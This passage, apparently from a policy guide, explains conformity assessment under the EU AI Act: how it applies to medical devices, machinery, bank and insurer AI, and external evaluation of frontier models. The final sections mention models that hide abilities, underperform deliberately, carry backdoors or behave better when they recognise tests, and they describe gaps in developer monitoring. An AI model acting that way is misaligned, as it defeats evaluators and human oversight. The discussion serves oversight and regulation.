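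The regulation was written for device assessments, but Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the same assessment. The company can therefore argue that the assessor must check its training data within the 90 days allowed for the product. The stadium company has no comparable protection under Annex VII. But a notified body with few AI specialists might have to choose between issuing the certificate late and checking the system superficially.

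### Switching off duplicate duties

Even within a single assessment, the AI Act and a product law can require the same work in slightly different words. Article 2(13) of the AI Act, added in 2026, allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in regulated products. It may do so only if the product law gives equivalent or better protection on the point in question and the limitation does not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details, which Parliament or the Council can block.

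The MDR already requires the mammogram company to have written procedures for design, suppliers, risk management and complaints. The Commission could accept those parts of the quality system and leave the company to add only what is specific to AI. The Commission could do the same for much of the risk management duty.

Data governance is a harder case because the MDR requires proof that a device performs as intended but has no detailed rule on how a manufacturer selects and labels training data. If the Commission stopped applying Article 10 of the AI Act because clinical evidence already shows the software works, assessors might no longer look for the problem with dense breast tissue. To count as "equivalent", product law must therefore cover the same danger, not just the same topic.

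The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine the risk and quality procedures of both laws. It must also ask the standards bodies for standards that cover both laws. These measures may help small companies more than the power in Article 2(13), because they can reduce duplicate paperwork without removing any duty.

### A robot that stops for a hand

In a hypothetical factory, a robot arm passes parts to a worker. An AI system monitors camera images and stops the arm if a hand comes too close. The system is meant to prevent injury, so it is clearly a safety component.

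Until July 2026, the robot would have followed the same path as the mammogram software. The AI Omnibus then moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. For products in Section B, little of the AI Act applies beyond the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing and the final provisions. The robot's AI can still be classified as high-risk, but its maker doesn't have to meet Articles 8 to 15 directly or follow Article 43, and the fines in Article 99 don't apply.

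A robot that uses machine learning for safety functions may need an outside check under the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires a notified body to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a model that stops learning before sale. If it doesn't, the maker might be able to do the assessment itself by following machinery standards.

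The notified body works under the Machinery Regulation alone and needs no AI Act designation. Annex XIV has no scope code for machinery.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must ensure a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a machine that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the new requirements.

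### The case for and against the move

In recital 42, the legislators justified the move by citing the overlap between the two laws and the specific nature of machinery. This makes engineering sense. If a robot arm moves at one metre per second and its AI needs 0.2 seconds to recognise a hand, the arm travels 20 centimetres before the brakes engage. An assessor therefore has to consider the AI, the speed and the brakes together, and a single set of machinery rules suits that. But Article 43(3) already allowed one body to assess everything at once, so the move mainly saves makers from reading and reconciling two laws.

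*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That will be true if the Commission writes the new requirements well and on time. The Commission missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk classification, and the AI Omnibus has no fallback if it is late again. In that case, robots would have only the general machinery rules, while medical devices would have to meet the AI Act in full. Parliament and the Council can reject the Commission's text but can't rewrite it, and rejecting it would prolong the gap.

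Some protection will probably disappear even if the Commission keeps to the timetable. The list of provisions it must reflect omits Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace. The factory would no longer have that duty for the robot, although general workplace safety law may require it to give some of the same information.

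The new rules must also take the form of health and safety requirements. If the robot recognises bare hands better than gloved ones, or light skin better than dark, that is a safety problem, which such requirements can easily cover. They are less suited to the privacy and fairness questions raised by a camera that also records how fast each worker moves. If the employer uses those records to evaluate staff, however, the AI Act applies to that use, which Annex III lists separately.

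### Would medical devices follow?

The Commission proposed the same move for medical devices on 16 December 2025, as part of a wider revision of the MDR and the related law on diagnostic tests. In March 2026 Parliament went further and voted to move every law in Section A to Section B, as Instituto Pedro Nunes' *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* reports. The Council disagreed. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the compromise of 7 May on the AI Omnibus left medical devices in Section A, so the full AI Act still applies to them. The industry association MedTech Europe immediately identified the MDR revision as the next opportunity to pursue the change.

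The proposal would guarantee patients less than the AI Omnibus guarantees factory workers. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must write AI requirements for machinery by a fixed date. Under the proposal, as Gleiss Lutz explains, the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts further rules for medical devices under the MDR. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, describes this as a power to adopt such rules in future, so the proposal leaves open whether and when the Commission would do so.

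MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defends the move with the example of a company that makes software to detect cancer in tissue samples, similar to the mammogram company. The maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor its product under the MDR, and the association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. But Article 43(3) puts the AI questions in the same assessment, so the dispute is whether these extra questions, such as those on training data, are worth the extra work.

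In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the campaign group Health Action International objects that medical devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the duties that give it meaning. It also doubts that copying AI requirements into the MDR would close the gap. The objection is stronger for devices than for machinery because the Commission would have no comparable deadline for copying the requirements.

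Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, criticised the committee for allowing exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. Its *Medizinprodukte* makes a similar complaint about the position the Council adopted on 8 December. Testing companies earn money from such checks, but their complaints suggest that the Council has become more willing to relax the AI rules since May, when it kept devices in Section A.

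MedTech Dive reports that the Commission expects the whole revision to save about €3.3 billion a year, though that figure covers far more than AI. The mammogram company would still need a notified body as long as its software stayed in class IIa or above. If the legislators lowered the software to class I, it would no longer need outside assessment or count as high-risk. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, so the company must prepare for August 2028 without knowing whether the AI Act's requirements will still apply to it then.

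## Credit scoring and insurance pricing: the financial supervisor as the outside check

Annex III lists credit scoring and health insurance pricing as high-risk uses of AI. Banks and insurers assess these systems through internal control, as the recruitment firm does, and don't need a notified body. But banks and insurers also need a licence to operate, and the authority that supervises them under that licence can already demand records and visit their offices. The AI Act makes the same authority responsible for checking these AI systems.

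In the examples below, each firm built its own system, so it is both provider and deployer. The high-risk class covers credit scores for people but not for companies, and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car or home insurance.

### What the existing rules replace

Financial law already requires banks and insurers to have clear responsibilities, internal controls and orderly records. Under Article 17(4) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 17*), a financial institution that follows those rules has met ten of the thirteen elements of the quality management system. It must still set up risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents for its AI.

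The paragraph adds that harmonised standards "shall be taken into account". A supervisor could therefore use EN 18286 to judge whether a bank's general governance extends to its AI. If the bank has an approval procedure for new loan products but none for retraining the scoring model, its governance has a gap.

Article 17(4) replaces only procedures. The scoring system must still meet Articles 9 to 15. A software company that sells scoring tools to banks cannot rely on Article 17(4), because it isn't a financial institution.

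The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for bank supervisors, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, it concentrated on credit scoring and told the Commission in a letter how existing law already addresses key requirements of the Act. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two sets of rules. For the bank in this example, the main overlaps are these:

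| Subject | What financial law already provides | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Internal governance rules | Add the three elements specific to AI |
| Documentation and logs | A place in the bank's existing records | Write the contents that Annex IV requires |
| Data and bias | EBA lending guidelines of 2020, which call for policies to detect bias and ensure data quality | Examine the training data as Article 10 requires |
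| Cybersecurity | The Digital Operational Resilience Act | Guard against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data |
| Monitoring during use | Internal governance rules | Suspend use and alert the authority if the system presents a risk |

The two sets of rules don't contradict each other, but they may require different checks. For example, a bank can have years of good data on loan repayment but very little on recent immigrants, because it rarely lent to them.

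### The supervisor's second job

Under Article 74(6), the national authority that supervises a financial institution also acts as its market surveillance authority for high-risk AI directly connected with its financial services. A bank's loan scoring falls under this rule, but a tool that sorts its job applications does not. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, paragraph 7 lets a member state choose another authority in appropriate circumstances if it ensures coordination.

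The financial supervisor keeps this role even if a bank builds its scoring system on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would otherwise supervise such a system, but Article 75(1) leaves it to the national authority when it belongs to a financial institution.

The authority also learns more about these systems than about a hiring tool. Article 27 requires banks and insurers to assess how a credit-scoring or health-insurance pricing system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints, and then send the results to the market surveillance authority. A private employer normally has no such duty for a hiring tool. But the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment, and since the AI Omnibus, the firm may complete parts of it by referring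 to its data protection assessment.

Some scoring may fall outside the Act. Many banks use logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about an applicant and converts the total into a probability of default. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI exclude systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", but don't make clear whether an ordinary scorecard is excluded. In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the ECB asked legislators to exclude logistic regression models from the high-risk class when banks use them alone for credit scoring. It argued that they are transparent and that the extra duties would do little to reduce risk. But a transparent model can still discriminate, so someone has to check whom the visible weight on a postcode, for example, disadvantages.

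### Insurance AI outside the high-risk class

The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* is the main guidance for the rest of an insurer's AI, such as motor pricing, claims handling and fraud detection. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed it to national supervisors in August 2025. It explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI and creates no new duties. It covers AI that is neither prohibited nor high-risk, so it does not apply to the health-pricing system.

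An insurer begins by judging the impact of each system. For customers, this depends on:

- how much data the system processes and how sensitive the data are;
- how many people it affects, including vulnerable people;
- how far it acts on its own, and whether it deals with customers or only supports internal work;
- what harm it could do to an individual, for instance through discrimination;
- whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion.

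The insurer also considers risks to itself, including business interruption, financial losses, legal breaches and reputational damage. If it expects a minimal impact, this assessment can be short. EIOPA sets no score at which a system becomes high-impact.

The result determines how much the insurer must do in each of six areas: fairness and ethics; data governance; documentation; transparency and explainability; human oversight; and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Strength in one area can partly compensate for weakness in another. For example, if an insurer can't fully explain how a system reads photographs and has no suitable alternative, it can use stricter data checks or more human oversight.

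EIOPA expects insurers to keep records of their data and modelling methods that would let someone trace and reproduce the results. An annex gives eleven examples of records for higher-risk uses, from the reasons for using AI to the security of the model. It suggests keeping the training data and all the settings, including the seeds of the random number generators, only for high-impact uses. An insurer that finds this too burdensome may use other measures that keep the model auditable. The examples come from a stakeholder group's 2021 report and are not binding.

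An insurer remains responsible for AI it buys. This also matters to firms that build their own systems, because EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) notes that many in-house systems contain bought-in components. The insurer should obtain information about a system's capabilities, limits, and training and test data. If the supplier withholds details to protect its intellectual property, the insurer can use contract clauses, its own tests or an external audit.

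The opinion mentions external audits only there, as one option among several. The firm's own compliance and audit functions carry out the regular checks that its use of AI is lawful. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive explanation of how a system works.

### A photo sorter and a motor tariff

A hypothetical insurer has two AI systems. One sorts photographs sent with home insurance claims so that employees can find pictures of the kitchen or the roof faster. The other sets premiums for 800,000 drivers without human review of each price. The second system has a high impact because motor insurance is compulsory, so a driver who can't afford it can't legally drive. The measures below illustrate how the insurer might apply the opinion, which doesn't prescribe them.

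| Area | Photo sorter | Motor pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Records | One page with the purpose, supplier, version and person responsible | All eleven types of record, including training data and settings |
| Fairness | No separate test, because employees see every photograph | Regular comparison of premiums and claims across groups |
| Explanation | A note that the software can mislabel rooms | Plain reasons for a customer who asks about a price, and a full account for the supervisor |
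| Oversight | Employees correct labels as they work | Actuaries approve changes and can return to the previous tariff |
| Testing | A sample of 100 photographs after each update | Tests before release and continuous monitoring |

Suppose the fairness test compares two districts where claims average €400 a year per driver. If premiums average €520 in one and €590 in the other, claims don't explain the €70 difference. The model may be using another fact about drivers as a substitute for their ethnicity, which would be unlawful proxy discrimination. EIOPA cites the Commission's examples from the rules on equal treatment of men and women. A motor insurer may charge more for a large engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, but it may not base premiums on body weight.

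The result also depends on which fairness metric the insurer uses. If claims averaged €450 in one district and €300 in the other, equal average premiums would satisfy one measure of group fairness but violate the actuarial principle that people with the same risk pay the same price. EIOPA leaves the choice of metric to the insurer, so a supervisor should read the reasons for the choice as well as the result.

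The insurers' association Insurance Europe objected to the draft opinion because it doubted that the draft avoided extending the AI Act's requirements to other uses. The objection was partly justified, since the six areas closely resemble the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But the motor tariff needs no conformity assessment, CE mark or entry in the EU database, and the final opinion expects very little of systems like the photo sorter.

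The AAE (2025), the association of European actuaries, wants proportionality to depend on the impact on customers as well as the size of the firm. EIOPA's method largely does this because it grades each system, so an insurer with 20 employees that prices compulsory cover would still need serious fairness tests. But the insurer grades its own system and saves money if it chooses a low grade. EIOPA plans to examine from August 2027 how national supervisors handle this.

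### Where outside testing and audit enter

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to withstand cyberattacks and technical failures, whether or not they use AI. Most firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, but their own employees may run the tests if they are independent.

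Selected firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. Authorities select firms based on their importance to the financial system and their technology risks, and the smallest firms are exempt. A test normally takes place at least every three years, and the attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must use external testers. Other selected firms may use their own testers but must use external ones for every third test. An insurer tested every three years could therefore go nine years between external tests.

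Such a test could show that an intruder can lower the bank's cut-off score or feed forged incomes into its model, but it wouldn't reveal unfair treatment of honest applicants, because the testers aren't looking for it.

If an outside company hosts the bank's scoring model and the service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 of DORA also requires the contract to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and the supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. Several banks can share one audit. The bank could use these rights to check how the supplier controls changes to the model, but they don't necessarily cover the supplier's training data.

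European authorities can inspect suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Would a financial supervisor notice discrimination?

Financial supervisors exist largely to keep firms solvent, and a model can discriminate without threatening a bank's solvency. Suppose 10,000 applicants would all repay their loans, 9,000 of them born in the country and 1,000 abroad. The model rejects 10% of the first group and 25% of the second. The bank loses some interest on 1,150 good loans, but the loans it makes perform as forecast. Its accounts don't show the difference in rejection rates, and it can't easily discover the error because it never sees whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

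The ECB's own statements support this concern. The ECB doesn't apply the AI Act, and it wrote that prudential supervisors, who watch over banks' soundness, generally "will not or cannot review requirements and pursue breaches" under the Act.

National authorities receive a separate mandate under the AI Act. *Recital 158*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives them full powers to enforce the Act, including its rules on biased data. It also names the authorities for consumer credit, mortgages and insurance sales, whose work is closer to customer protection. In the Netherlands, for example, one authority supervises how financial firms treat customers and another supervises the firms' financial soundness. Even prudential supervision can uncover some causes of bias. According to the Linklaters account, the ECB held workshops with 13 banks in 2025 on credit scoring and fraud detection,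 and found that few had effectively adapted their data management to AI.

The reply shows that a financial supervisor can act against discrimination, but not that it will make this a priority. A country that gives the job to a prudential authority without hiring people who understand discrimination will probably get thorough checks of the bank's controls but few checks of its rejections. Choosing another authority under Article 74(7) could bring in that expertise, but would mean giving up a supervisor that already knows the bank.

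Poor information sharing makes the problem worse. Article 74(7) requires national authorities that supervise banks under the AI Act to report relevant findings to the ECB. The ECB asked for an explicit right to share information with them, because its secrecy rules otherwise prevent it, but the amended article doesn't contain one. If ECB inspectors found that a bank's scoring data left out most immigrants, the market surveillance authority might have to discover the fault for itself.

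Sharing information wouldn't settle every conflict. The models banks use to calculate capital requirements are not high-risk, but banking law requires them to play an essential role in lending decisions, so they are closely linked to credit scoring. A prudential supervisor might want the bank to keep a variable that improves its forecasts of default, while the market surveillance authority wants it removed because it stands in for nationality. The ECB expects the two authorities to examine the models at different times, so the bank might rebuild its model for one and then have to defend the change to the other.

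## The most capable AI models: evaluators hired by the developer

The first outsider to test a new model from the most capable class is usually an external evaluator chosen by the developer. The AI Office can also examine a model, either itself or through experts it appoints. Unlike a bank, the developer does not need a licence, and it does not need a certificate from a notified body.

In the examples below, a fictional developer plans to release a model on 1 June 2027. The model writes software, answers questions about biology and can work alone for days.

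### What Article 55 requires

A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

Article 55(1) gives the provider of such a model four duties. It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

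None of these duties mentions an outside evaluator, and recital 114 allows either internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". A company could therefore read the Act as letting it do all the testing itself, but the AI Office may disagree. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls involving outsiders a key element of assessing systemic risk and cites Article 55(1)(b). The wording is loose, but it suggests that the Office would question a developer that never let anyone else test its model.

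Under Article 55(2), a provider can rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

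### When the developer must bring in outsiders

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a full risk assessment before release. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. Every signatory must cover at least these four risks:

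- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Appendix 3.5 requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to conduct model evaluations in addition to the developer's own. The rule applies to each risk separately, so if a laboratory tests the fictional model's knowledge of viruses, the developer still needs an external evaluation of the model's ability to break into computer networks. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see.

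The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. It also suggests a public call of 20 business days as one way to find evaluators. If the developer did one after the other, it would have to publish its call by early April 2027, or earlier to leave time for negotiating contracts.

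Two exceptions let a developer release a model without this outside evaluation.

### The exception for similarly safe models

Suppose the developer also wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version of a model it released in 2026. It can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm;
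- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- no known difference between the models, for instance in architecture or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

The developer must know the reference model well, and is presumed to if it built the model itself. The reference model must also have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the model's report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without meeting these last two conditions, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

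The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this exception as covering models "already proven comparably safe". Under the Code, however, the developer makes the comparison itself and explains it to the AI Office afterwards, which is a lower standard than proof.

The exception could also let small improvements add up without outside testing. An exempt model still goes through the rest of the risk assessment, so it can apparently become the reference for the next model. If each release scored two points higher than the last on a virology test, and the developer judged each gain harmless, the fifth exempt model would be ten points above the only one that outsiders had tested. The Code requires developers to leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison, but it doesn't require them to compare each new model with the one that outsiders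 tested.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete everything it skipped.

### The exception for a failed search

The other exception applies if the developer searches early for evaluators, promptly notifies those it has identified and still fails to appoint a qualified one. It may then go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify using the exception in its report to the AI Office.

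For example, the fictional developer might normally release a model that solves up to 40% of a set of dangerous biology tasks, but lower that limit to 30% because nobody else has checked the result. The Code doesn't specify how large this adjustment should be. A developer could also write that it had considered the uncertainty and found the risk acceptable anyway.

The Code also does not define what makes a search for an evaluator serious. If a developer offers four days of access and reserves the right to suppress the results, an evaluator may refuse, and the developer would then have failed to appoint anyone mainly because of its own terms. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the offer as well as the list of refusals.

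### What earlier drafts asked for

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester, according to The Decoder, a news site on AI. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. One was solely about outside assessors and called for independent assessment of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final chapter has ten commitments, and its rule on outside assessors is now in an appendix and covers only model evaluations.

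The narrower rule leaves out important judgments by the developer. An evaluator can measure how well a model plans a cyberattack, but the developer also has to judge who would misuse the model, whether its filters would stop them and how much danger is acceptable. Under the March draft, an outsider would have assessed more of that reasoning. Industry lobbyists wanted a still weaker Code that encouraged outside assessment without requiring it.

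The Berlin think tank interface had proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search for an assessor failed. The final Code suggests a public call of the same length (20 business days), but it also exempts similarly safe models. It does not include the accreditation scheme for assessors that interface had also wanted.

### Proportionality and small developers

Under the Code's principle of proportionality, how closely a developer examines a risk, and especially how much it documents and reports, should match the size of that risk at each stage of the model's life. A developer need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. The exception for similarly safe models follows from this principle, since testing a weaker copy of a tested model for a second month would cost a lot and probably reveal little.

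The Code also applies the precautionary principle where scientific data are missing or poor. This principle can conflict with proportionality. If nobody knows whether the fictional model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, the developer can't prove that the risk is small enough for light scrutiny, so precaution should prevail.

SMEs and small mid-caps may put less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They may ask the AI Office for help finding or equipping evaluators, though the Office doesn't have to provide it. In a small company, one member of the supervisory board can oversee systemic risk instead of a committee. The Code doesn't exempt small companies from outside evaluation.

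Few companies that train such models are small in the ordinary sense, but some could legally count as small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). A start-up with 200 researchers, €1 billion from venture capital funds and no sales yet could qualify because its turnover is below the limit. It could claim that it lacks the capacity for a detailed report, but the claim would be weak given its funding.

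### What the AI Office receives

By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released.

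The Model Report must explain in detail why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would no longer be true. It must contain all results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the fictional model scored low on a biology test but refused to answer in three of the five samples, a reader could suspect that the score reflects safety training rather than a lack of knowledge.

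The developer must include any available reports from its external evaluators, explain why it chose them, describe the access they had, and say whether and how their findings influenced the decision to release. It can also arrange for the evaluators to describe their access directly to the AI Office. This is better because they have less reason than the developer to make the arrangement look good.

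Existing confidentiality agreements can keep an evaluator's report out of the file. The developer would still have to report any results that mattered to the risk, but could leave out the evaluator's interpretation, such as a warning that a week was too short to draw any conclusion.

The file should also include any reports from outside security reviewers. The Code calls for regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer decides whether it is. A company with a large security team can therefore decide that it needs no outside reviewer, even if the same team designed the defences. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

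The public gets only a summary of the Model Report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Testing after release

Outside checks continue once the model is on sale. For each systemic risk, the developer must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are exempt from this requirement too.

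These evaluators have better protection than those who test before release. The developer must publish the criteria by which it selects them and may not retaliate against them for their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service. It normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. But by then the public is already using the model, and if the developer has published the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies.

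### What evaluators can find with different access

"Adequate access" can mean anything from a chat window to a view of the model's internal calculations. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, each including the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it makes possible |
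|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, chain of thought, versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, the developer's statements about its own tests | Finding obvious dangers and weak safeguards |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each piece of output | The methods behind the developer's tests, settings for tools | Measuring more precisely and drawing out hidden abilities |
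| AL3 | Viewing and changing internal states, retraining towards a goal the evaluator sets | Full internal reports, detailed contents of the training data | Looking for backdoors and deliberate underperformance |

The difference between the first two levels is partly statistical. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance. If a million people asked the same question, about a hundred of them would get the answer. An evaluator who can read the output probabilities can calculate how likely a particular wording is without waiting for it to appear, but there may be many dangerous wordings, so the evaluator still has to know what to look for.

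At the third level, an evaluator can examine what happens inside the model while it answers. This could reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger like the scarf pattern that might fool the stadium software. More time or documents don't make up for lacking this access.

The Code defines "appropriate" measures as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to these standards. They consider AL1 the minimum and AL2 the current state of the art. They place AL3 beyond the state of the art because they found no case of outsiders testing a closed model with that much access. This is their own reading of the Code, based on what companies had made public.

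The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most capable models accept as best, so an industry that gave its evaluators little access could make that the norm. The Code partly corrects for this by stating that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art. On the researchers' scale, that means AL2, which they consider clearly within reach for today's developers.

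Giving evaluators more access increases the developer's security risk. An evaluator who can see output probabilities may be able to infer parts of the model's design, and deeper access could help a thief reconstruct its parameters. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators run their analyses there. Unlike the stadium company's notified body, an external evaluator doesn't have to exhaust all other means before getting deep access, but the developer may take the security risk into account.

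Outside evaluators have lacked time more than any other resource. Charnock and colleagues report that they had about a week, or less, to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, after Anthropic had signed the Code. The researchers describe 20 business days as a requirement, but the Code gives that period only as an example, so a shorter one isn't automatically a breach. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or find out whether a fault in their own software caused a low score.

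Even generous access doesn't help much if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would elsewhere. The Code requires developers to minimise this risk, but a good result is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test.

### Scoring the evaluators

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It doesn't specify how much income from one client amounts to dependence. For people who evaluate models, it gives examples of suitable qualifications, including a relevant PhD, a published, widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field.

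The AI Office wants to turn these general conditions into a scoring system. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the subject. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended on 15 July. It presented a proposal to score evaluators on two sets of criteria:

- qualification, meaning knowledge of the particular risk and the skills to evaluate a model for it;
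- independence, meaning freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

The European Commission's account of 21 October describes the response as positive, with some questions and concerns. Participants asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report, but says its answers are current views that may change as the field develops. It also refers to communicating "parts of" the system, so evaluators may not learn exactly how they are scored.

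Financial independence will be hard to score. An evaluator with a yearly income of €4 million might receive €1 million of it from the fictional developer, and losing that client would force it to dismiss staff. But few organisations can test a model for biological risks, and most of their possible clients are the same handful of developers. A strict limit of 10% of income per client would therefore rule out many specialists, while a loose limit would allow evaluators that could not risk offending their largest client. If foundations or governments funded part of the work, a strict limit would be easier to meet.

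A developer could still hire an evaluator with a low score, since the proposed scores don't amount to a licence. But the developer must explain its choice in the Model Report, and the office that designed the scores reads that explanation.

### An outside reading of a safety case

Evaluators can also examine a developer's written argument that its models are safe enough, often called a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that safeguards would probably stop most kinds of misaligned behaviour before they led to catastrophe. The report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

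Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

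The reason a model's risk is low matters for the next model. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, the same safeguards may also keep a more capable model safe, but an argument based on the model's limited ability gets weaker with each release.

The review also shows that withheld material can change a judgement. METR saw the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving the examples out, since they could show an attacker where the monitoring fails.

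The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they couldn't check the evidence. If the report had overstated how many model actions Anthropic monitors, the reviewers would have had no logs to compare it with.

Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another danger, that models could speed up AI research faster than people can control. METR had far more material this time and worked under different terms.

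| | Review of 20 October | Review of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
| Material | Anthropic's internal report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| Disclosure of redactions | The review states that there were none | METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it |
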